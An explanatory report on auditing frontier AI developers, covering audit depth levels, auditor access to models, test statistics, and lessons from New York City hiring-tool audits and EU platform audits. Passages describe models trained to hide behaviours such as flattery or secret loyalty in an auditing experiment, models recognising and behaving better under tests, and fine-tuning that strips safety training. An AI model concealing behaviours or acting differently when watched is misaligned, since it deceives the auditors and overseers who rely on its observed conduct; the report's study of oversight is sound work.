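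Level 3 removes most of the sampling. Over several years, a lead auditor and specialists can examine any system, decision or relevant internal message, and can see all of a model's parameters. They follow major decisions as the company makes them, while software monitors for undisclosed changes. Someone other than the company must pay for the audit. The auditors should catch most concealment, including any large secret training run, but they could miss a plot that corrupts the monitoring software or involves tampered chips.

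Level 4 borrows from arms control and assumes that a well-resourced company is trying to cheat. Several independently chosen teams inspect data centres at short notice, take some chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. They also use logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. These measures should expose even fairly small secret training runs. A company could still escape detection with an entirely new method of evasion or by exploiting an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography. The paper says that such audits might one day be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

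Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. This second group could include, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They acknowledge that level 1 would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards, but argue that it is better than self-assessment alone.

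### From a promise to a finding

Some promises are hard to audit, including one in Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy's third version provides for a Risk Report every three to six months. It also says the company will "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public external review of these reports, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A developer could hardly break this promise, because even minimal effort, such as emailing one possible reviewer, might count as working towards a practice.

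Suppose the fictional company that supplies the CV tool's language model copies the promise into its own framework. Before looking at any evidence, the auditor could turn the promise into this criterion: *for every risk report, the company gives an outside reviewer the full unredacted text and publishes the review within 90 days, or a named executive records why not.* The criterion is stricter than the promise, so missing it would show how far the company had got without proving that it had broken its word.

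The auditor would then ask for:

- every risk report from the past year, with its publication date;
- invitations to reviewers and contracts with them;
- a list of the documents each reviewer received, and when;
- the published reviews;
- emails and minutes about any report that nobody outside reviewed.

A level 1 finding might be: "Over three weeks, we read the company's two risk reports and the documents it gave us. An outside organisation reviewed one section of the first report. We found no outside review of the second. Management told us that no reviewer was available, and we did not verify this."

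At level 2, the finding might continue: "Over four months, we also read internal emails and interviewed 11 employees. Two reviewers were available for the second report, but each wanted six weeks, and the head of product refused to delay publication. Nobody recorded a reason. Management's explanation to us was inaccurate."

The second finding is more useful because it identifies who made the decision and why. It also gives readers a reason to doubt management's other statements. Neither finding shows whether the model is dangerous.

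### What have laboratories let outsiders see?

According to Brundage and colleagues, nobody had carried out a frontier AI audit that fully met their definition by January 2026. British and American government institutes had tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed. Outsiders had also criticised OpenAI's risk assessment for its downloadable gpt-oss models, based partly on unpublished drafts. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese systems before release.

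METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has done many of the deeper published reviews. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to take harmful actions on their own that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic shared unredacted drafts and other material with METR. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first level 1 audits. METR warned that its methods would not have worked against a developer that tried to game the review.

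In May 2026, a later, more critical review by METR (2026) concluded that a section of Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The section relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's small sample and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence, including its own tests. It published its reviews of both the original section and a planned revision, so readers can see what changed.

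The widest exercise was the study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It examined whether AI agents used inside the companies could act against them. From 16 February to 16 March, METR tested internal models, read the models' written reasoning, and reviewed non-public evidence about risks in controlling the agents. The companies could decide which confidential evidence METR published, but had no editorial control. The study went well beyond testing one public model, though four weeks is short for a level 2 audit of even one company.

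In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with access similar to an employee's. According to *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. The article also reports that Anthropic doesn't pay METR and cannot veto its reports, but can require it to remove some kinds of information.

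METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared three weeks after the announcement and examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose this and describe what was missing, so readers know about the gap but have to take METR's reasoning largely on trust.

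SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, expects auditors to find it harder to criticise a company that gives them a desk and invites them to Friday drinks (quoted in Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

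The May review is decent evidence that METR will criticise Anthropic in public, but METR wrote it before its staff had desks there. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. An AI company that invited its evaluators can end the arrangement after a bad report, which a bank cannot do with its government examiners.

### Can anyone audit without an agreed standard?

Brundage and colleagues concede that there are no accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. Financial auditors, by comparison, can check a company's books against detailed accounting rules. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Two competent auditors could therefore study the same company and disagree about whether it is safe enough, and the company could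 hire the more lenient one.

The paper proposes using provisional criteria. Auditors would start with the law, international standards, industry practice and the company's own promises, and ask experts to fill the gaps. They would set the questions and the measure of success before seeing the results. A group of evaluators has published a first standard, AEF-1, which covers access, independence and disclosure of conflicts of interest, among other things.

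This works well for checking factual claims. For example, METR did not need an agreed threshold for catastrophic risk to notice that a missing survey answer did not mean "no". This works less well for deciding how much risk is acceptable, because a company can reject a limit that no law requires.

The paper also suggests measuring how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. But simple agreement could make auditors look more reliable than they are, because two auditors who each passed 90% of claims at random would still agree 82% of the time. A better trial would include claims with known errors and count how many each auditor found.

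### How quickly does an audit go out of date?

If a developer changes its main product every two weeks, a yearly audit might test only the first of that year's 26 versions. Anthropic's own reports also go out of date quickly. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi notes that the company's August 2026 report covered events only up to 15 July and that a month now seems like a long time.

Brundage and colleagues propose checking things more often the faster they change. Auditors would study governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and review training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happen. Software would continuously monitor a product's behaviour and settings for changes. Auditors would list the conditions each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion would lapse or be downgraded if one of them changed. For example, an auditor might certify a chatbot only with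 a particular model and filter. If the company relaxed the filter, the certificate would carry a warning until someone had reviewed the change.

Software can detect when a company replaces a model, but not easily when its head of safety stops objecting to releases. There is also no agreement on how large a change must be to require a new review. People would soon learn to ignore a system that raised an alarm after every small update.

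The objection also applies less to audits of past conduct. If an Illinois auditor finds that a developer ran 38 of the 40 safety tests it promised in 2028, that finding will still be true in 2035. But it will be little help in judging the model released the week after the audit, so a yearly report is better for holding a company to account than for deciding whether to use its latest product.

### Does a clean report create false confidence?

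Financial auditors have struggled for decades with public misunderstanding of what an audit promises. Many people believe a clean audit means there is no fraud, but auditors promise only reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no major errors. The Enron and Wirecard scandals showed how costly this misunderstanding can be.

A clean report from a weak audit should only slightly lower the estimated chance that a developer has a serious safety problem. Suppose 20 of 100 developers have such a problem, and a weak audit finds 40% of these problems without raising any false alarms. It would give 92 developers a clean report, and 12 of those would still have a problem. A clean report would therefore lower the estimated chance from 20% to 13%. If the audit found 90% of the problems, the chance would fall to about 2%, but the report could look identical to a customer.

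The proposed remedy is for each report to state its level, its scope, what the auditor could not see and any reservations. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against the company. The company may publish a summary, but the auditor has to confirm that it is fair.

These limits should help insurers, regulators and large customers, who have the time and the motive to read them. They will probably help the public less. METR's review in May could be reported as "Outside experts agree that AI risk is very low" or "Outside experts reject company's safety case", and each headline would leave out half of what METR found. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring any company that advertises an audit to state the level and the main exclusions in the same place. A developer with a level 1 report would then have to disclose there that the auditor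 had relied largely on the developer's own statements.

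## What access and tests does an auditor need?

The access a developer grants limits what an auditor can find out, however skilled the auditor is. Suppose an auditor examines the language model that the CV firm gets from its supplier. For each kind of access, the table gives a question that the auditor couldn't answer with only the access in the rows above.

| Access | What the auditor gets | A question it can answer |
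|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | Inputs and outputs | Does the model score a CV lower if it shows a career break? |
| Some internals ("grey-box") | Also the probability of each answer, or the chance to train the model further | Could a little extra training bring back an ability that the developer suppressed? |
| Full internals ("white-box") | Also the model's parameters (or "weights") and its internal values as it works | Does the model work out applicants' sex from CVs that don't state it? |
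| Context ("outside-the-box") | Documents, training data, staff | Did the company see a worse result before release and ignore it? |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) takes the first three terms from software testing and introduces the last.

### What each kind of access adds

An auditor who can only query the model can send it 2,000 pairs of CVs that are identical except for a career break and compare the scores. This shows how much the break changes the scores but doesn't explain why.

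An audit's findings can depend on which versions of the model the auditor may query. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside test of OpenAI's flagship model before its release on 17 November. SecureBio queried versions with the safeguards on, partly off and removed. With all the production safeguards on, the model refused every request in one set of dangerous requests. With the separate biological filters switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of them, so the filters had accounted for nearly all the refusals. SecureBio would have missed this problem if it had tested only the finished product. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters.

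Grey-box access can greatly reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. A language model gives each possible next word a probability and then usually picks one partly at random. Suppose the model answers "reject" to a certain CV 2% of the time. An auditor who sees only answers might ask 1,000 times, get 20 rejections and conclude that the true rate is between 1.3% and 3.1%. With access to the probabilities, the auditor can read the rate from a single query, at least for one-word answers.

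Grey-box access may also include *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this may not remove the underlying knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training. If a model still fails at a dangerous task after this kind of fine-tuning, the auditor has much better evidence that it lacks the ability.

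With white-box access, the auditor can try to predict an applicant's sex from the model's internal values while it processes a CV. If no prediction method does better than chance, the model probably can't treat applicants differently based on their sex. This is stronger evidence than a long list of fair decisions. If a method does better than chance, the auditor still has to find out whether the model uses the information when it scores people.

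Documents and staff are a separate source of evidence, and an auditor could have access to them without having the model's parameters, or the reverse. Training data can show that a model has already seen the test questions, which would make its score meaningless. Internal results show what the company has already tested. Companies sometimes share very little of this evidence. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case in which OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own, a statement METR could report but not check.

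Researchers use the access labels in the table differently. Charnock and colleagues count basic fine-tuning as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues put it closer to white-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" to mean access to the logs, instructions and tool records of a system in use. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor had access to.

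### Are queries enough?

When Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024, outsiders tested private models almost entirely through queries. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks to try. A developer who knows the test queries can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor can use queries to prove that a failure exists, but no finite number of queries can guarantee that there are no failures without further assumptions. With access to the model's internals, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input push the model towards a failure, which is usually faster than guessing.

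*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least the ability to query the system. Queries let auditors see how the actual system responds, with less risk of leaks than deeper access. This is compatible with the position of Casper and colleagues, who never proposed doing without queries.

A later experiment is harder to reconcile with their view. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to confess it. An AI agent then questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, which required no access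 to the tested model's internals, and raised the success rate to between 52% and 58%. Tools that read or altered the internals did worse than these three, and one lowered the rate to 22.3%.

So deeper access doesn't automatically produce a better audit. But the auditor in this experiment was an AI agent that often failed to use what its tools found, and a human specialist might have done better with the same access to the model's internals. The best-performing tools also needed more than a public chat window, such as the ability to write the first words of the model's reply, and their advantage largely disappeared on the models hardest to audit. Nearly all the researchers belonged to Anthropic or its fellowship programme, and a developer like Anthropic would have less to hand over if queries were enough. The researchers did release the models and tools so that others can check the result.

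The experiment also tested only one of an auditor's tasks. It did not include fine-tuning the model to look for suppressed abilities, and an auditor cannot learn from prompting a model that the company ignored a bad result.

Charnock and colleagues refine the older argument by treating access to the model, information about it and time separately. They propose three levels and match them to the EU code of practice, which requires "appropriate" access. Queries and minimal information might be enough for a small update. A large jump in capability would call for grey-box access and substantial information, and white-box access would be for cases such as a release that depends on the test results. Matching access to the stakes seems right, although somebody has to decide that an update is small before anyone has tested it. Stephen Casper co-wrote this paper, the older one and the proposal by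 Brundage and colleagues, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Giving auditors more time may be the easiest improvement. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the 20 business days in the code. A week is enough to run existing tests and find obvious faults, but usually not to design new tests or repeat failed ones. SecureBio had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for three working weeks before its final report, but received the updated launch candidates only a week before the deadline. Starting earlier gives testers more time, but the company may still change the model they are testing.

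### What developers fear, and how to reassure them

Developers don't reject outside assessment altogether. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, describes it as helpful "in appropriate contexts". Developers' objections are mostly about the risk of information leaking.

The worst leak would be of the model's parameters, but lesser access also carries some risk. Charnock and colleagues note that a skilled analyst can work out a model's size and parts of its design from the probabilities it returns. An auditor who works for several developers might also carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues answer that employees may pose a greater risk of this, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

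Some obstacles are legal. Brundage and colleagues point out that privacy law limits access to some datasets and that export controls may stop foreign nationals from seeing certain information. A British auditor might therefore have to leave part of an American company's files to an American colleague. Researchers who test models without an invitation risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions proposals for a "safe harbour", an agreement that would protect evaluators who act in good faith.

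There are three main ways to give deep access without handing over the model.

The first is a remote connection. The auditor sends a test program to the developer's servers, the program runs on the real model, and only the results come back. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access if the auditor can run any analysis but can't copy the parameters. The auditor could first develop the program on a mock model. But if an auditor collected enough of certain results, someone could use them to reconstruct the parameters. The developer therefore needs a right to object to particular requests, and someone else should decide whether the objection is reasonable.

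The second option is for the auditor to work on the developer's premises, in a secure room with the developer's computers. International inspectors already visit nuclear facilities, where the secrets are at least as dangerous. The developer can give auditors accounts that expire, record every file they open, and divide the work so that no one sees everything. This option gives the auditor the most flexibility, but the developer controls the building and can watch which tests the auditor runs.

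The third is a *trusted execution environment* or secure enclave, a protected area of a chip that keeps data confidential even from whoever operates the machine. The developer loads the model, the auditor loads the tests, and neither can see what the other loaded. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that runs safety benchmarks this way. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a similar system on Nvidia chips, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials involved only small models that were not in commercial use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that results from one protected chip may reveal too little about a model that runs on many chips.

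These methods address most of the concern about theft. A developer can reasonably refuse to send its parameters to an auditor's laptop, but the risk of theft is a poor reason to refuse an analysis on the developer's own servers. EU law is more cautious and gives notified bodies access to a model's parameters only as a last resort. The methods protect trade secrets less well, because an auditor eventually has to explain a finding to people who are not allowed to see the evidence.

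### What thousands of clean tests prove

Suppose an auditor with good access runs a large number *n* of independent tests and finds no failures. If the model fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is roughly e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This chance drops to 5% when *pn* is about 3, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

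| Clean tests | Failure rate is below about | Failures this still allows in a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The acceptable number of failures depends on their severity. One hundred a day may be fine if each is a clumsy sentence, but not if each is a usable recipe for a nerve agent.

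The limit of 1 in 10,000 holds only if none of the 30,000 tests fails. A single failure raises it to about 1 in 6,300. Judging every answer would also take a person 1,000 hours at two minutes each, so auditors tend to use another AI model as the judge. If that model misses one failure in five, finding no failures in 30,000 tests supports a limit of only 1 in 8,000.

All of this assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, and they rarely are. Suppose every test CV is in English, but a tenth of the real applicants write in Polish and the tool misreads 2% of their CVs. The tool would fail 2,000 times in a million uses, or 20 times the supposed maximum, even though it never failed in testing. Similarly, an auditor who asks 300 questions 100 times each has 30,000 answers but has learned about only 300 situations.

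The limit is also little use when people look for failures on purpose. Random tests would almost never find a trick that works on one input in a billion, but once someone posts it online, thousands of people can use it within hours. Auditors therefore need to attack the model themselves. Even then, the worst behaviour they find through inputs is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do, as *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) explains.

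A third problem is that a model may behave better than it would in ordinary use if it recognises that it is being tested. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of such recognition than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, according to the summary reproduced in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

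If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, running more tests doesn't solve the problem, because three million clean results could be as poor a guide to ordinary use as 300. Test recognition also weakens the best argument for queries, which is that they show how the system really behaves. Records of real use are therefore valuable, but they contain customers' private data and don't exist before release.

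### When the audited system changes

Different changes to a system put different findings out of date.

The CV firm gives the model a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that comes before each CV. If someone at the firm adds the line "prefer candidates with recent experience", the tool may start to mark down people who have just returned from parental leave. The bias test is then out of date. An earlier finding that the model contains little information about viruses would still hold, because its parameters haven't changed.

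A new tool can undermine that finding as well. If the firm connects the model to a search engine, the model can find applicants' photographs and ages, which the auditor had confirmed were missing from the CVs.

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so an auditor can't safely rely on earlier tests of its behaviour or internals without a new check. This applies even to small changes, since a few harmful examples can be enough to undo safety training.

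EU law requires a new conformity assessment only after a "substantial modification". A one-line change to the instructions might not meet that threshold but could still invalidate the auditor's evidence.

An auditor can deal with part of this by recording a digital fingerprint of every component, a short code that changes whenever the component changes. Checking the fingerprints later shows whether customers are using the system that the auditor tested. For the CV tool, this requires two companies to cooperate. As *AI Forensics* explains, a business that uses another company's model typically holds the logs and instructions but not the parameters or training data. The CV firm could prove which system prompt it used on 3 May, but might need its supplier's help to prove which model answered.

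The auditor can also store the tests and run them again after each change to the system. At two cents a test, 30,000 tests cost $600, which is affordable even for weekly updates. The developer must not see the questions, so repeat tests need the same security as the first ones. The stored tests cover only what the old system could do, so the auditor needs new ones when the system is given a new tool.

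## What have legally required audits of algorithms shown so far?

Illinois will only start requiring audits of frontier developers in 2028, so the best evidence on compulsory audits comes from two older laws about other algorithms. New York City has enforced yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. The EU requires yearly audits of very large online platforms, which published their first audit reports in late 2024.

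### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies from using certain automated tools to assess job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tools at least ten business days before using them. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, sets out these duties in its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

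The main figure in a bias audit is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. If a tool shortlists 50% of men and 30% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.6. The auditor calculates the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

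US federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Under that law, an employer could publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although it might lose a discrimination case.

### The employer decides whether the law applies

The text of the law, New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A*, defines tools broadly, including any computational process derived from machine learning, but a tool counts only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the city's rules recognise three such cases: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion people had reached.

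If an employer in New York bases 40% of its shortlisting decision on a CV tool's score, 35% on a recruiter's rating and 25% on education, the tool needs an audit. If the employer swaps the first two weights, the tool no longer needs one, though it will still help to reject most of the same people. The employer decides for itself whether the tool needs an audit and does not have to report that decision to anyone.

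In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many employers had complied. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers then checked what the students had found, wrote to the employers, and counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice.

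The students found no audit for more than nine in ten employers, but the study can't show how many of these employers broke the law. Some may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs. Some may have emailed their notices to applicants, or posted their audits on pages that the students never found. Others may be breaking the law, for example by keeping an unfavourable audit private. Since outsiders don't know which employers the law covers, they can count those that comply but can't calculate what share do not. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Their sample also consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is a poor guide to warehouses or restaurants.

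Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. The law therefore changed at least one company's behaviour, but nobody knows whether the recruiters who replaced the tools were fairer.

### What the published audits measured

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8, but these ratios came from audits that employers chose to publish. In interviews for a companion study, auditors estimated that many of the hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. An employer's lawyers may recommend withholding an audit because a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs much more than the fines. Fines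 run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasts all year costs at most $547,500.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. They reported that 53% of the 116 audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier result, which was a percentage of ratios rather than of audits. If 2.3% of ratios are low and occur at random, about half of all audits with 30 ratios will contain at least one. A single low ratio is weak evidence of bias, because small groups produce extreme ratios by chance. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team published its data and code for others to check.

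More worryingly, in 83% of the audits the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants, which makes the ratios less reliable. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.9, and another 40 applicants did not state their sex. If all 40 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would fall to 32% (45 of 140) and the ratio to 0.64. If all 40 were women whom it selected, the ratio would rise to 1.21.

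Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for every audit that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others. The second figure is more realistic, but still high enough that a published ratio of 0.9 may mean little.

Some audits used "test data" instead of data from real applicants. The city allows this when an employer has too few real cases, and its 2023 guidance set no requirements for the test data. In at least one audit, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Random scores favour no group on average, so this method would give any tool a good result, even if the tool discriminated against women.

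An employer may also rely on an audit that pools data from many companies if the employer contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. If a supermarket chain supplies 500 of the 100,000 applications in such an audit, readers can learn almost nothing from it about how the chain hires.

Even complete data can mislead if the metric doesn't match how the employer uses the tool. In the example below, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the employer interviews the 200 applicants with the highest scores.

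| | Men | Women | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored above the median | 500 | 500 | 1.0 |
| Got an interview | 140 | 60 | 0.43 |

An audit based on the median would report perfect equality.

Ratios of selection rates can also make a large difference in errors look small. The first version of the fictional CV tool missed 12% of qualified men and 18% of qualified women, so a qualified woman was 1.5 times as likely as a qualified man to be left out. The tool therefore shortlisted 88% of qualified men and 82% of qualified women, for an impact ratio of 0.93. That version failed the firm's own test but would easily have satisfied the four-fifths rule.

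### The city found one problem and the state found 17

The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, although applicants seldom know that software has rejected them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged this enforcement "ineffective" after reviewing the two years to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the city had checked the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

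State auditors also made test calls to 311, New York City's public hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency responsible. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The small number of complaints is therefore very weak evidence that employers were complying.

The city took its 32 companies from lists of companies that had published an audit, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. An employer that kept a bad result private would not have been listed, so the 17 problems were found among the more cooperative companies.

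The agency replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly and consult the city's technology office. It declined to investigate why so few people complain, and would not commit to looking for violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account of the review largely matches those of two law firms.

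According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the agency has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a new research division under Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official who became commissioner early that year. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Employers probably face a greater risk of investigation than in 2024, but none of this shows that more of them are publishing audits.

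At least one state has borrowed from the law but left out its central requirement, bias audits. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, explain that Connecticut's new rules will require employers to notify people about such tools from October 2027. Courts may, however, consider an employer's own bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim.

### Yearly audits of very large platforms

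The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook and Google Search, to pay for an independent audit every year (Article 37). The auditor checks whether the company complies with the Act, including its duties to explain how it recommends content and to assess and reduce "systemic risks". In this law, the term refers to dangers such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, not to the capabilities of AI models.

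Auditors must reach "a reasonable level of assurance" when they assess compliance, according to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024). Financial auditors give the same level of assurance, which means high but not absolute confidence.

Auditors must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" for each obligation (Google, 2025). If the opinion is not "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timeframe for them (quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, 2023). The company must then publish a response and justify any decision not to follow a recommendation.

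The first 19 services published their reports in November and December 2024. Auditors had assessed the services against 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the 19 audits (DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025)). FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, one of the most common auditors of hiring tools in New York, audited Wikipedia.

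*From regulation to reality*, written by KPMG staff and published in Compact, counts negative reports for 18 of the 19 services. That figure combines "adverse" opinions with "qualified" ones, which normally mean that the auditor found compliance except on particular points. A platform could therefore get a negative report after failing only a few of its obligations.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the 21 platforms and two search engines audited in the second round. Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026), also of KPMG, write that transparency was among the difficulties that round revealed.

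### What did the auditors compare the platforms with?

Many duties in the Digital Services Act are vague, such as the duty to deal with reports of illegal content in a "timely" manner. Suppose a platform defines this as answering 90% of reports within seven days, and the auditor finds that it answered 93% in that time. The auditor's opinion is positive, even though a threat could have stayed online for six days after someone reported it. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), published by the DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, draws attention to benchmarks that the platforms had defined for themselves. The Observatory counts the disclosure of these benchmarks among the useful parts of the audit reports, because it lets outsiders argue about them. An auditor in Illinois will have a similar problem when a developer has written its own framework.

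Researchers also criticise the reports for relying on what companies told the auditors. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) analyses the reports of 19 platforms and search engines and explains that doubts about platforms' own data have led to repeated calls for outside verification. An audit that mostly describes a company's internal procedures does little to settle those doubts. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* cites EY's report on Facebook, which detailed internal processes meant to stop advertisers from targeting people by religion or ethnicity. An auditor could test those processes more directly by setting up accounts and trying to buy such an advertisement.

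*Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of first-round audit reports on services including Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, found that the audits used inconsistent methods and varied in technical depth. Two platforms may therefore have received the same audit opinion after quite different examinations.

One remedy would be for auditors to draw their own samples. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) is about the role of sampling and legal content analysis in these audits. Suppose a platform reports that it removes 95% of the illegal posts that users flag. An auditor picks 400 flagged posts at random, and lawyers find that 60 were illegal. If the platform removed 45 of those 60, its removal rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 63% to 84%. The auditor then has good reason to doubt the platform's figure after a review of only 400 posts.

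Systemic risk is the hardest part to audit. An auditor can check in minutes whether a platform offers a feed that is not based on profiling, but it is much harder to judge whether the platform has properly assessed how its recommendations affect an election, because there is no agreed way to measure the effect or decide how much of it is tolerable. An auditor can more easily confirm that the company wrote a risk assessment and followed a procedure. The DSA Observatory traces the style of the first audits to the habits of financial and sustainability auditing, and questions how much accountability they can provide for these new duties. Audits of frontier AI developers will raise the same difficulty, since they will consist largely of similar judgments about risk.

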